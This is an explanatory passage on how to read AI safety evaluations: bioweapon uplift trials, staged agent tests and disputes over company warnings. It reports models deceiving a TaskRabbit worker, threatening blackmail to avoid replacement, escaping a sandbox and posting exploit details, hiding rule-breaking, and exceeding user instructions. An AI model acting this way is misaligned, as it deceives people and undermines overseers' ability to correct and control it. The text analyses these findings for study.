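Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, against 1 of 25 without it. Marcus described this as four times the success rate, but it is also a difference of 12 percentage points and rests on five people. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five high scorers would still land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also pointed out that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 biologists did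 every task, so the five results aren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain abler people, all five would tilt in its favor.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked whether there was more to such experiments than statistical significance. A significant result shows that a difference is unlikely to be luck, but not whether it matters. OpenAI's original report included most of the caveats that the headlines left out. OpenAI admitted that it did not know what level of increased access to information would be dangerous. It also said that its study could detect only very large effects, and that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

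### Claude Opus 4 and an uplift that led to safeguards

Anthropic measured a much larger uplift in 2025 and acted on it. For the Claude Opus 4 card, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

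| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

These are average scores for plan quality, not success rates like those in the laboratory trial, but the same two measures apply. Opus 4's uplift is 38 points, or a ratio of 2.53.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the capability and released the model with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. This was a precautionary verdict of the kind described in the previous section, and it was based on more than the trial. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one long virology exercise, above the 0.80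 threshold that Anthropic had set for ruling the capability *in*, and Deloitte's experts saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

Caution was reasonable because the trial was too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from one of 2.8. If the internet group's true average were at the top of its range and the Opus group's at the bottom, the ratio would be 1.3. If the extremes were reversed, it would be more than 6. Both pairings are unlikely, but the true ratio could plausibly be on either side of 2.8.

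No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in this trial. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan from everyone in the Opus group would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, and if this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach. Readers who see that a model stayed below a threshold should check whether the test could have shown it crossing.

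Hong and colleagues also gave their novices models from the Opus 4 series, among others. Similar models therefore multiplied scores on a written plan by about 2.5, while a laboratory trial detected no gain in finished work. These results are compatible because a model can improve what people write in two days without improving what they can do in a laboratory over eight weeks. The laboratory trial's interval is also wide enough to include a ratio of 2.5.

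### Why a null result is not a safety verdict

Low power is the most common reason a trial misses a real effect, but a large trial can also miss one if it tests the wrong people. The participants in the laboratory trial were beginners who worked alone. OpenAI also tested individuals, in sessions of at most five hours, and did not let GPT-4 browse the web or use other tools. An attacker might have training, partners and a year to work. However, the laboratory trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. A result for one kind of person on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how much or how little a model would help other people with other tasks.

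Results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and was published the following February. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology, the level it uses for help to novices. Someone who cites the trial to dispute that rating is relying on tests of models more than a year older than the ones OpenAI rated. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that leading models could do.

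A low score can also come from weak elicitation. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that readers often can't tell whether a model lacks an ability, the testers failed to draw it out, or safeguards blocked it. In the 2024 study, the biologists gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but the two groups used different versions. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, against 1% of the biologists'. The students' smaller gain of 0.25 may therefore be due as much to the safeguards as to their having less expertise.

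Safeguards were less of a problem in the laboratory trial, but many participants didn't use the models fully. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyze. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping less, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better training might have produced more uplift, though people who used the models more did not do detectably better on the one task where the researchers could check.

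Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is another reason for caution. Testers saw it in OpenAI's Astra models. If a model performs worse when it notices a test, a trial will understate what it can do for a real attacker. A paid participant's request for a plan to acquire a biological weapon probably looks more like a test than a beginner's question about why some cells have died. It would therefore help to compare a model's performance on dangerous tasks with its performance on harmless ones of similar difficulty. If it did much worse on the dangerous tasks, a null result would be much less convincing, though this would not prove that the model was holding back, since ordinary refusals could cause the same gap.

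Finally, an effect too small for any trial to detect can still matter if enough people try. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 people a year attempt a biological attack and 1 in 10,000 succeeds without AI, which makes two successful attacks a year. A model that multiplies the success rate by 1.4 would raise this to 2.8, or four extra attacks every five years. The success rate would rise by only 0.004 percentage points, and a trial would need more than a million people in each group to detect that change reliably. If only 20 people a year made the attempt, the same model would add less than one successful attack in a thousand years. The number of people who try therefore matters as much as the uplift, and an uplift trial can't measure that number.

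### How a trial could rule out a large uplift

Null results can still be useful. No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, as Marcus pointed out, but a large enough trial can show that it is smaller than some amount. Medical researchers do this to show that a cheap drug is about as good as an expensive one. They decide in advance on the largest difference they would accept as unimportant, called the margin, and then check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it.

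Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which looks for an improvement, and did not set a margin of this kind. Their interval stops at 6.9 points, so it would have passed if they had declared beforehand that a gain of less than 10 points was tolerable, but failed if they had set the margin at 5. The margin has to be set in advance because someone who has seen the result can pick whichever number suits them.

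A defender of the mid-2025 models could judge the laboratory trial against Anthropic's uplift threshold of 2.8 times, which was published before the trial began. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is below that threshold. This may be the best reassurance the trial offers, but the margin is narrow, and the result covers only novices and models that the companies have since replaced. It also depends on Anthropic having set the right threshold.

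Tighter margins require far more people. At the success rates in the laboratory trial, researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain, and about 2,400 for a 2-point gain, assuming that AI makes no difference. Each person in the original trial had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, so trials of that size would be extremely expensive. OpenAI also pointed out that every trial using real threats teaches more people about them, and it kept its own study small partly for that reason.

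Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by recording partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. For each task, they estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. Counting only the people who finished would miss this. Partial progress doesn't show how many more people would eventually have succeeded, though some might have with more time.

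McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what result would rule a capability out. If a system card gave that margin as a number, readers would know what "meaningful" means in "we found no meaningful uplift."

### Uplift mistaken for imminent catastrophe

Readers can also overestimate the risk. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) has an alarming headline, but OpenAI expected only that some of its upcoming models would reach the High level. The story included a "reality check" explaining that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new kinds of biological weapon and was mainly concerned about help for novices. People who saw only the headline could easily have thought an attack was imminent.

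Coverage of the Opus 4 card showed a similar contrast. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* added in its headline that the models could "create biological weapons". In Anthropic's trial, people wrote plans, and every participant made critical errors. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* reported that Deloitte's experts saw increased risk, but also that the models made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

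The figures from that trial are easy to misread. The 63% is a grade for a document, not the share of people who could build a weapon, and a ratio of 2.53 doesn't mean 2.53 times as many attacks. Anthropic said it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. Soon after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked that question about the Opus 4 tests as a whole in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

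A better plan increases the danger only if planning was the obstacle. OpenAI found in 2024 that a quick search could already turn up step-by-step methods, yet bioterrorism remained rare. It inferred that access to laboratories and practical skill were the more likely obstacles. The laboratory trial fits this view. Only 9 of 153 people finished the core tasks in eight weeks, with the equipment and materials provided. If AI did double a novice's chances, which the trial doesn't rule out, about one in seven would finish this simplified version. That would be serious enough to justify safeguards, but most novices would still fail.

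## How to read an alarming result from an agent test

In an agentic test, the model does the dangerous work itself, whereas in an uplift trial it helps people attempt it. An agentic test takes many steps and gives the model tools such as email, a web browser or a command line, usually in a setting the testers invented. The result reads like a short story, so it spreads more widely than a statistical result would. People who retell it often distort it by saying the model decided on its own to do things the testers told it to do.

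It helps to sort the acts in the story into *requested* acts, which the testers or a user they simulated told the model to do, and *unprompted* acts, which the model added. A requested act mainly shows capability, while an unprompted one is evidence of propensity. Three well-known cases, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, mix the two kinds differently.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The oldest case takes up a few lines in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. According to the system card, the model used TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to ask a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The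 model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

ARC's evaluation team later published the transcript. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* makes clear that people did much of the planning:

1. The testers told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it.
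2. The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker. A researcher typed and clicked on its behalf, since ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, and was "fairly forgiving" of unclear commands.
3. The worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed handing the puzzle to a second copy of itself.
4. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.
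5. The model sent the worker a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle. A second one appeared. At this point the worker asked about robots, and the model lied.
6. The worker solved the second puzzle too. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but by the time it submitted the answer, the puzzle had timed out. The researcher didn't want to press the worker further and ended the run.

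So the model never got into the account. OpenAI's version ends with the worker providing the results, which is true but suggests success, and it leaves out the researcher's hint. ARC allowed such hints at the time because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is a reasonable aim, but because of the hint, the episode can't show what GPT-4 could do alone.

The lie, however, was the model's own. Nobody told it to deceive the worker or suggested an excuse. (The testers did supply the false name, so the worker already had reason to think that a person called Mary was paying.)

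The headline on Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*, published by Vice, gets the order wrong. The model claimed to be vision-impaired only after it had hired the worker, who had already opened the account and solved one puzzle. Cox couldn't have known this from the card, and he warned readers that some details were unclear. Near the end, he reported ARC's actual finding, that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating itself and acquiring resources. A Telegraph headline, preserved in AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* (2023), said ChatGPT posed as a blind person "to pass" an anti-bot test, but the model didn't pass the test. Business Insider's *The latest version of ChatGPT told a TaskRabbit worker it was visually impaired* (2023) wrongly described ARC, an outside tester, as part of OpenAI.

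Futurism made the opposite mistake when it reported that the testers had told the model that it "should not reveal that I am a robot". The card attributes those words to the model's own reasoning, and the writer probably misread the phrase "when prompted to reason out loud". The error makes the one clearly unprompted act in the story look like obedience to an order.

ARC's finding that GPT-4 was ineffective has limits too. In the full passage, OpenAI says that ARC would have to test the final version, and train it further for the task, before anyone could judge the risk reliably (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023, reproduced by the AI Incident Database). In a later study, ARC Evals gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, and they completed only the easiest. The released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version. ARC's team had also become more careful with outsiders.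 In a phishing exercise (tricking people into giving up passwords), it used a volunteer as the target and didn't let the agents email anyone outside the organisation.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail emails

Anthropic's best-known test used a fictional company and fictional people. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes asking the model to act as an assistant at the company. It gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

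The model threatened blackmail unprompted, but its only other option was to accept its replacement. Anthropic designed the scenario this way to draw out the extreme behaviour. It found that the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical ways to save itself, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

The famous 84% is a share of rollouts, meaning complete runs of this scenario. It comes from a version in which the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. (When the emails implied that the replacement had different values, the rate was higher still.) Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". The two statements are compatible because the 84% applies only once someone has built the right trap, while "rare" covers everything else that Anthropic tried. To get from one to the other, a reader would need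 a further number:

share of all sessions with blackmail = share of sessions in which such a situation arises × 0.84

Nobody has measured the first factor. If, for illustration, it were one in ten million, about one session in 12 million would end in blackmail.

The headline on PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gives the figure as "84% of rollouts", a term few readers know, and doesn't mention the scenario. It also describes "it" as deceiving more than any other leading model an outside tester had studied. These two claims are about different versions of the model. The 84% is for the Opus 4 that Anthropic released, while the outside tester, Apollo Research, had examined an early snapshot, a version saved partway through training.

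Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even inside the company. It had found the snapshot fabricating legal documents and leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself, though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, a known fault. In most of its prompts, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none of them resembled the prompt of an ordinary helpful assistant.

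Anthropic largely fixed the fault before release, partly by restoring training data that it had left out by accident. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but it believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. A reporter who wrote that Anthropic had resolved Apollo's concerns would therefore have been relying on Anthropic's own judgment. Reporting that Apollo had opposed the release of Claude Opus 4 would also have been inaccurate, because Apollo's objection was to an earlier version.

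Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 showed concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" but did not pose a major new risk. It judged the model about as inclined to misbehave as its predecessors, but said the risk might still rise somewhat because Opus 4 was more capable and people would probably give it more powerful tools.

Anthropic later ran simulated scenarios of this kind on 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to its account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from different companies sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The early headlines named Claude because Anthropic had run the test and published the result, not because the behaviour was peculiar to Claude.

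Anthropic also helped shape the coverage's portrayal of the models as humanlike villains. In its account, it compared them to a trusted employee who turns against the company and attributed their behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning".

### Why blackmail led the news

The blackmail test made the headlines, but it takes up three paragraphs on one page of the Opus 4 system card, while the tests on weapons take up about 16 pages. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 were a precaution against biological weapons and were unrelated to the blackmail.

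Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* explains, several sentences in, that the safety level is largely about weapons. But the word "ability" in its headline is misleading, because any chatbot can write a threatening email, and the news was that this one tended to do so. Notebookcheck told readers that the rise in blackmail "underscores why" Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. A reader who believed this would misunderstand what the safeguards were for and would probably miss the biological risk.

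Blackmail makes a good story because it has a victim and a motive, and readers know the plot from films. Quartz opened its report with lines from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, before setting out most of Anthropic's caveats. The biological result is harder to report, because a reporter has to explain a control group, a ratio of 2.53 and a verdict of "cannot rule out". Novelty probably helped the blackmail story too, since Anthropic had published tests on weapons before but never a detailed assessment of whether a model might act against people's wishes.

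Attention to the blackmail result obscured findings about models that followed harmful instructions. Anthropic wrote that many of its *most* concerning results were of this second kind. Early candidates for Opus 4 would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Nolan (2025) covered this for Fortune in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, along with Anthropic's statement that it had largely fixed the problem. The headline sounds as if a real engineer had been at risk, but the article served its readers well by also calling the blackmail test "fictional and highly contrived" and explaining the two options.

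The card also advises users to be careful with system prompt instructions like "take initiative". If Opus 4 has such an instruction and a command line, and comes across serious wrongdoing by its users, it will frequently lock them out of systems or email the press and the police. It may do this while acting on incomplete or misleading information. A business could easily write "take initiative" into a prompt without expecting any of this.

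### Claude Mythos Preview and the sandbox

In the third case, from April 2026, the model's most dramatic act was one it had been told to attempt. Testers were evaluating an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything else. A simulated user told the model to try to get out and to find a way to contact the researcher in charge. The model reached the internet and sent the researcher a message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites.

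The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) separates these parts by covering only the posting. It excludes the escape and the email because the model had instructions to do both, and it excludes any later misuse of the posted details because the available evidence didn't establish any. It also records Anthropic's statement that the model did not access its own weights or the company's internal systems.

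The point about the weights matters because "escaped" suggests that the model itself got away. To run beyond Anthropic's control, a model would need a copy of its weights on an outside computer. Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox computer it was operating, which Anthropic kept separate from the system that held the weights and ran the model. Anthropic still reasonably regarded the escape as evidence of a potentially dangerous capability.

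Retellings vary in how well they separate what the model was asked to do from what it did unasked. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* says that the model told the researcher after succeeding at a task it had apparently been asked to do, and singles out the posting as more worrying. Landymore's Futurism article, *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, makes the same distinction in its text, but its headline mentions only the escape. Claw Times acknowledges that a user asked for the escape, then lists three "unrequested" actions that followed. One of them is the email to the researcher, which the user had requested, so the model appears to be boasting when it was following instructions.

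The headline of *Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence*, which ends by saying Anthropic "won't release it", runs together three facts that were not one chain of events. The hidden evidence came from episodes other than the sandbox escape, in which early versions of the model broke a rule and seemed to conceal it. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions in internal testing, and it saw no clear case in the final version. It held the model back mainly because the model was good at finding security flaws, though critics dispute how good.

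Even a rate below one in 100,000 can produce many cases if people use the model heavily. At ten million interactions a day, again an invented figure, it could mean up to 100 cases daily. People outside Anthropic may also have used a model described as "an early version", since the company had shared some early versions with pilot users.

Some less famous incidents are probably better evidence about ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists two of them alongside the sandbox episode. In one, the model published a piece of internal code on a public site against the user's wishes. In the other, it was asked to stop one job and shut down more than that. Both happened during routine work for Anthropic staff, not in a staged scenario. A customer is far more likely to encounter mistakes like these than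 an escape.

### Five questions for the story

The same five questions would have prevented nearly all of these misreadings.

| Question | GPT-4 and TaskRabbit | Claude Opus 4 and blackmail | Mythos Preview and the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the testers ask for? | Hire a human; later, by way of a hint, get the worker to solve a puzzle | Act as an office assistant and weigh long-term consequences for its goals | Get out of the sandbox and contact the researcher |
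| What did the model add? | A lie about its eyesight | A threat to reveal an affair | Public posts about how it got out |
| How often? | One published run | 84% of runs of one version of the scenario | One reported episode |
| Which version? | An early one | The released model | An early one |
| Was anyone outside the test affected? | Yes, a worker | No, the engineer was fictional | The posts were public, but no misuse is known |

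The first two answers can overlap, because testers can steer a model without giving it an order. Another test of Opus 4 shows how much the starting point matters. When the model had reason to believe that an earlier copy of itself had already begun an unauthorised escape from Anthropic's servers, it generally continued the attempt. It very rarely started one itself. Anthropic suspects that it was deferring to its earlier self as it would defer to a user. The headline "Claude tries to escape" would be fair for the scenario in which an escape had already begun, but misleading for the one in which the model had to start it.

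Asking the third question shows how little readers can learn from a single episode. OpenAI published the TaskRabbit exchange as an illustration. An example chosen because it is interesting shows that something can happen, but not how often.

A staged test can still hurt people outside it. The entry for Incident 498 lists the TaskRabbit worker as harmed. The harm was small, since the worker received payment, a tip and a good review, but the model lied to them and they had not knowingly joined an experiment. Much more serious cases followed in 2026, when agents in cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of real organisations. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures of such incidents.

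### How much a staged result is worth

A sceptic can fairly argue that the blackmail result owes more to the testers' scenario than to Claude. The testers put an affair and a threat of replacement into one mailbox and told the model to think about its goals, and the model continued the story. Some evidence suggests that models do pick up roles this way. Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because it had trained on transcripts of those experiments. A model may also notice that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic also found no sign that the tendency to blackmail carried over to ordinary use.

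But if an agent has access to a real mailbox, it makes little difference to the recipient whether the model meant the threat or was role-playing. The sceptic's argument therefore gives good reason to think the situation is rare, but less reason to think the behaviour is harmless when the situation arises. The argument also becomes weaker as companies give agents more access to email and internal systems, because that access is part of the set-up Anthropic had to invent.

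Anthropic's comments on Apollo's tests suggest that artificial tests can still be useful for comparing models. Anthropic noted that artificial details, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", left the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still found the increase in misbehaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. When two models take the same test, its artificiality affects both, so a large difference in their results probably reflects a difference between the models, although it could mislead if one model recognised the test more often than the other. In the blackmail test, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than earlier Claude models. Few headlines mentioned this finding, though it may be more informative than the 84% figure itself.

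Staged tests also give developers a chance to correct a disposition before it causes harm. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's safety work, told Axios that behaviour like Opus 4's was the reason for thorough testing. The GPT-4 that lied to a worker in 2023 couldn't finish logging in to a website, so its willingness to deceive a stranger had little practical effect. Three years later, a version of Mythos Preview broke out of a secured computer and then posted its exploit in public. A tendency to go beyond instructions is much more dangerous in a model that skilled, and the safest place to discover it is a staged test run by researchers.

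## How to weigh the charge that a warning is marketing

When a company warns that its own AI model is dangerous, some readers conclude that it is advertising. A dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, and customers and investors want powerful models. The charge matters because most of what the public hears about dangerous capabilities comes from companies that sell AI. People have made this charge since at least 2019, when it was made about GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

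### GPT-2 and the origin of the suspicion

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It instead released a version about a thirteenth of the size, called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes to OpenAI.

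The reaction from researchers was quick and mostly hostile. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarized their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the better objection that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing academics, and had published a list of risks without rigorously assessing any of them. One of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse," and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the alarm was justified.

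Howard was undecided. He estimated that another organization could reproduce GPT-2 for about $100,000, so withholding it would give everyone a couple of months to prepare but wouldn't stop a foreign government.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and published the full version that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that researchers had shown extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By 2024, anyone could train a comparable model for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

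The feared harm never came, but OpenAI can't credit its caution for that, because anyone could download the full GPT-2 model after November 2019. The fear was therefore wrong, or at least early, but that doesn't make it insincere. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 "harmless" and still thinks the concern was highly reasonable at the time. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, has also defended it. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that many security experts had thanked the company, and that demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent harm before acting would be very dangerous.

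Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both signed the 2019 announcement and later went to Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. When Anthropic withheld a model in 2026, many people were reminded of that announcement.

### The case against the Mythos warning

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser. Through Project Glasswing, selected companies would use the model to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

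Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that testers had made the job easier by turning off a browser's sandbox, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He still accepted the demonstration as proof that regulators and engineers needed to prepare.

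Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, stressed that Mythos's reported abilities were not new, since Anthropic had already said that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found over 500 serious flaws. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. That is a fair description of a 16.5-point gain, but Mythos also failed about half as often. Newport concluded that readers should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone verifies it.

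The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. In the same post, he wrote that the new models build effective exploits without human help and that the people panicking were right about the problem. Both views can hold, because an announcement can be true even if a company times and stages it for publicity.

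Much of these critics' case rests on one experiment, so they are less independent of each other than they seem. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a security company, had tested small, cheap models on the flaws from Anthropic's announcement. Schneier cited his results, and Newport cited them twice, once under Fort's name and once as a finding by the chief executive of Hugging Face, who had only passed on Fort's words. A reader pointed out the mistake in the comments on Newport's blog.

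### Whether Fort set the same task

Fort's tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which he describes as "narrower probes", were much narrower than Anthropic's. Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program and a short request to find a vulnerability. Fort cut out the flawed function, explained its purpose and asked each model about that code alone.

All eight models Fort tried spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, even though the prompt told the models which behaviour to consider. Fort also asked them how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible answers, but they didn't have to build anything, and none suggested splitting an oversized attack across 15 requests, as Mythos had done.

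Two days after the announcement, at a critic's suggestion, Fort gave six models the *repaired* FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a vulnerability that wasn't there. This makes the perfect score on the original FreeBSD test look weaker, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight.

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, tested several models under conditions closer to Anthropic's. It gave them tools and the right file but did not point them to the right function, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems).

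| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | A whole program | Found | Found |
| Semgrep, models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | The right file | None found it | None found it |
| Fort, eight cheap models | The flawed function, with context | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 in full |

Anthropic picked these two flaws because Mythos had found them, so Mythos's row was bound to look good. The other rows still show how much a model's success depends on where it is told to look. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reports more success with the same two named models, though Vidoc claims only that the "key building blocks" were already available.

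Fort never claimed that cheap models could do the whole job alone. He argues that a well-designed system can find the suspicious code first and then hand it to a cheap model. He later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way but made no such claim about the OpenBSD one. In June, Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counted three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in one release cycle. That is a decent argument that expert defenders don't need Mythos. It says less about an amateur attacker, who has no such system. (AISLE sells one, so Fort has a commercial interest in this dispute too.)

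### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on attacks the institute had designed itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network the institute built, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institute estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish at all. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

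In the institute's test, Mythos started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also included only ten attempts, so the result fits a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

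This was good support for the claim that Mythos was an unusually capable attacker. It didn't test the claim about thousands of unknown flaws, which needed other evidence:

- Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, and 271 of them came from Mythos, according to the penetration tester's review.
- The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, had Mythos scan his code. It found one minor flaw, and he called the affair "an amazingly successful marketing stunt." Other AI tools had already been through cURL and found a dozen or more.
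- On ExploitBench, Mythos built the most severe kind of attack for 16 to 18 of 41 browser flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed one or two.
- Anthropic's own update gave a total of 23,019 findings. Ottenheimer, a security blogger and a harsh critic, noted that people had checked only 1,752 of them. Of those, 90.6% were real, which makes nearly 1,600, but only 75 had been patched.

Anthropic's "thousands" was therefore mostly the model's own count, though the part that people checked held up well. Even so, Schneier (2026) wrote in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. His objection is fair, but it also undercuts his flat denial, as one of his readers remarked, because he couldn't know without the data either.

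The sceptics had a stronger case when they argued that Mythos would not stand out for long. In May, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 had also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 and completed a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete. By late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that models anyone can download had caught up. As with GPT-2, holding the model back could only delay the spread of similar capabilities, but outsiders had confirmed much of the danger in the case of Mythos.

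### What a commercial interest does to the evidence

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make the warning false. A simple formula shows why:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

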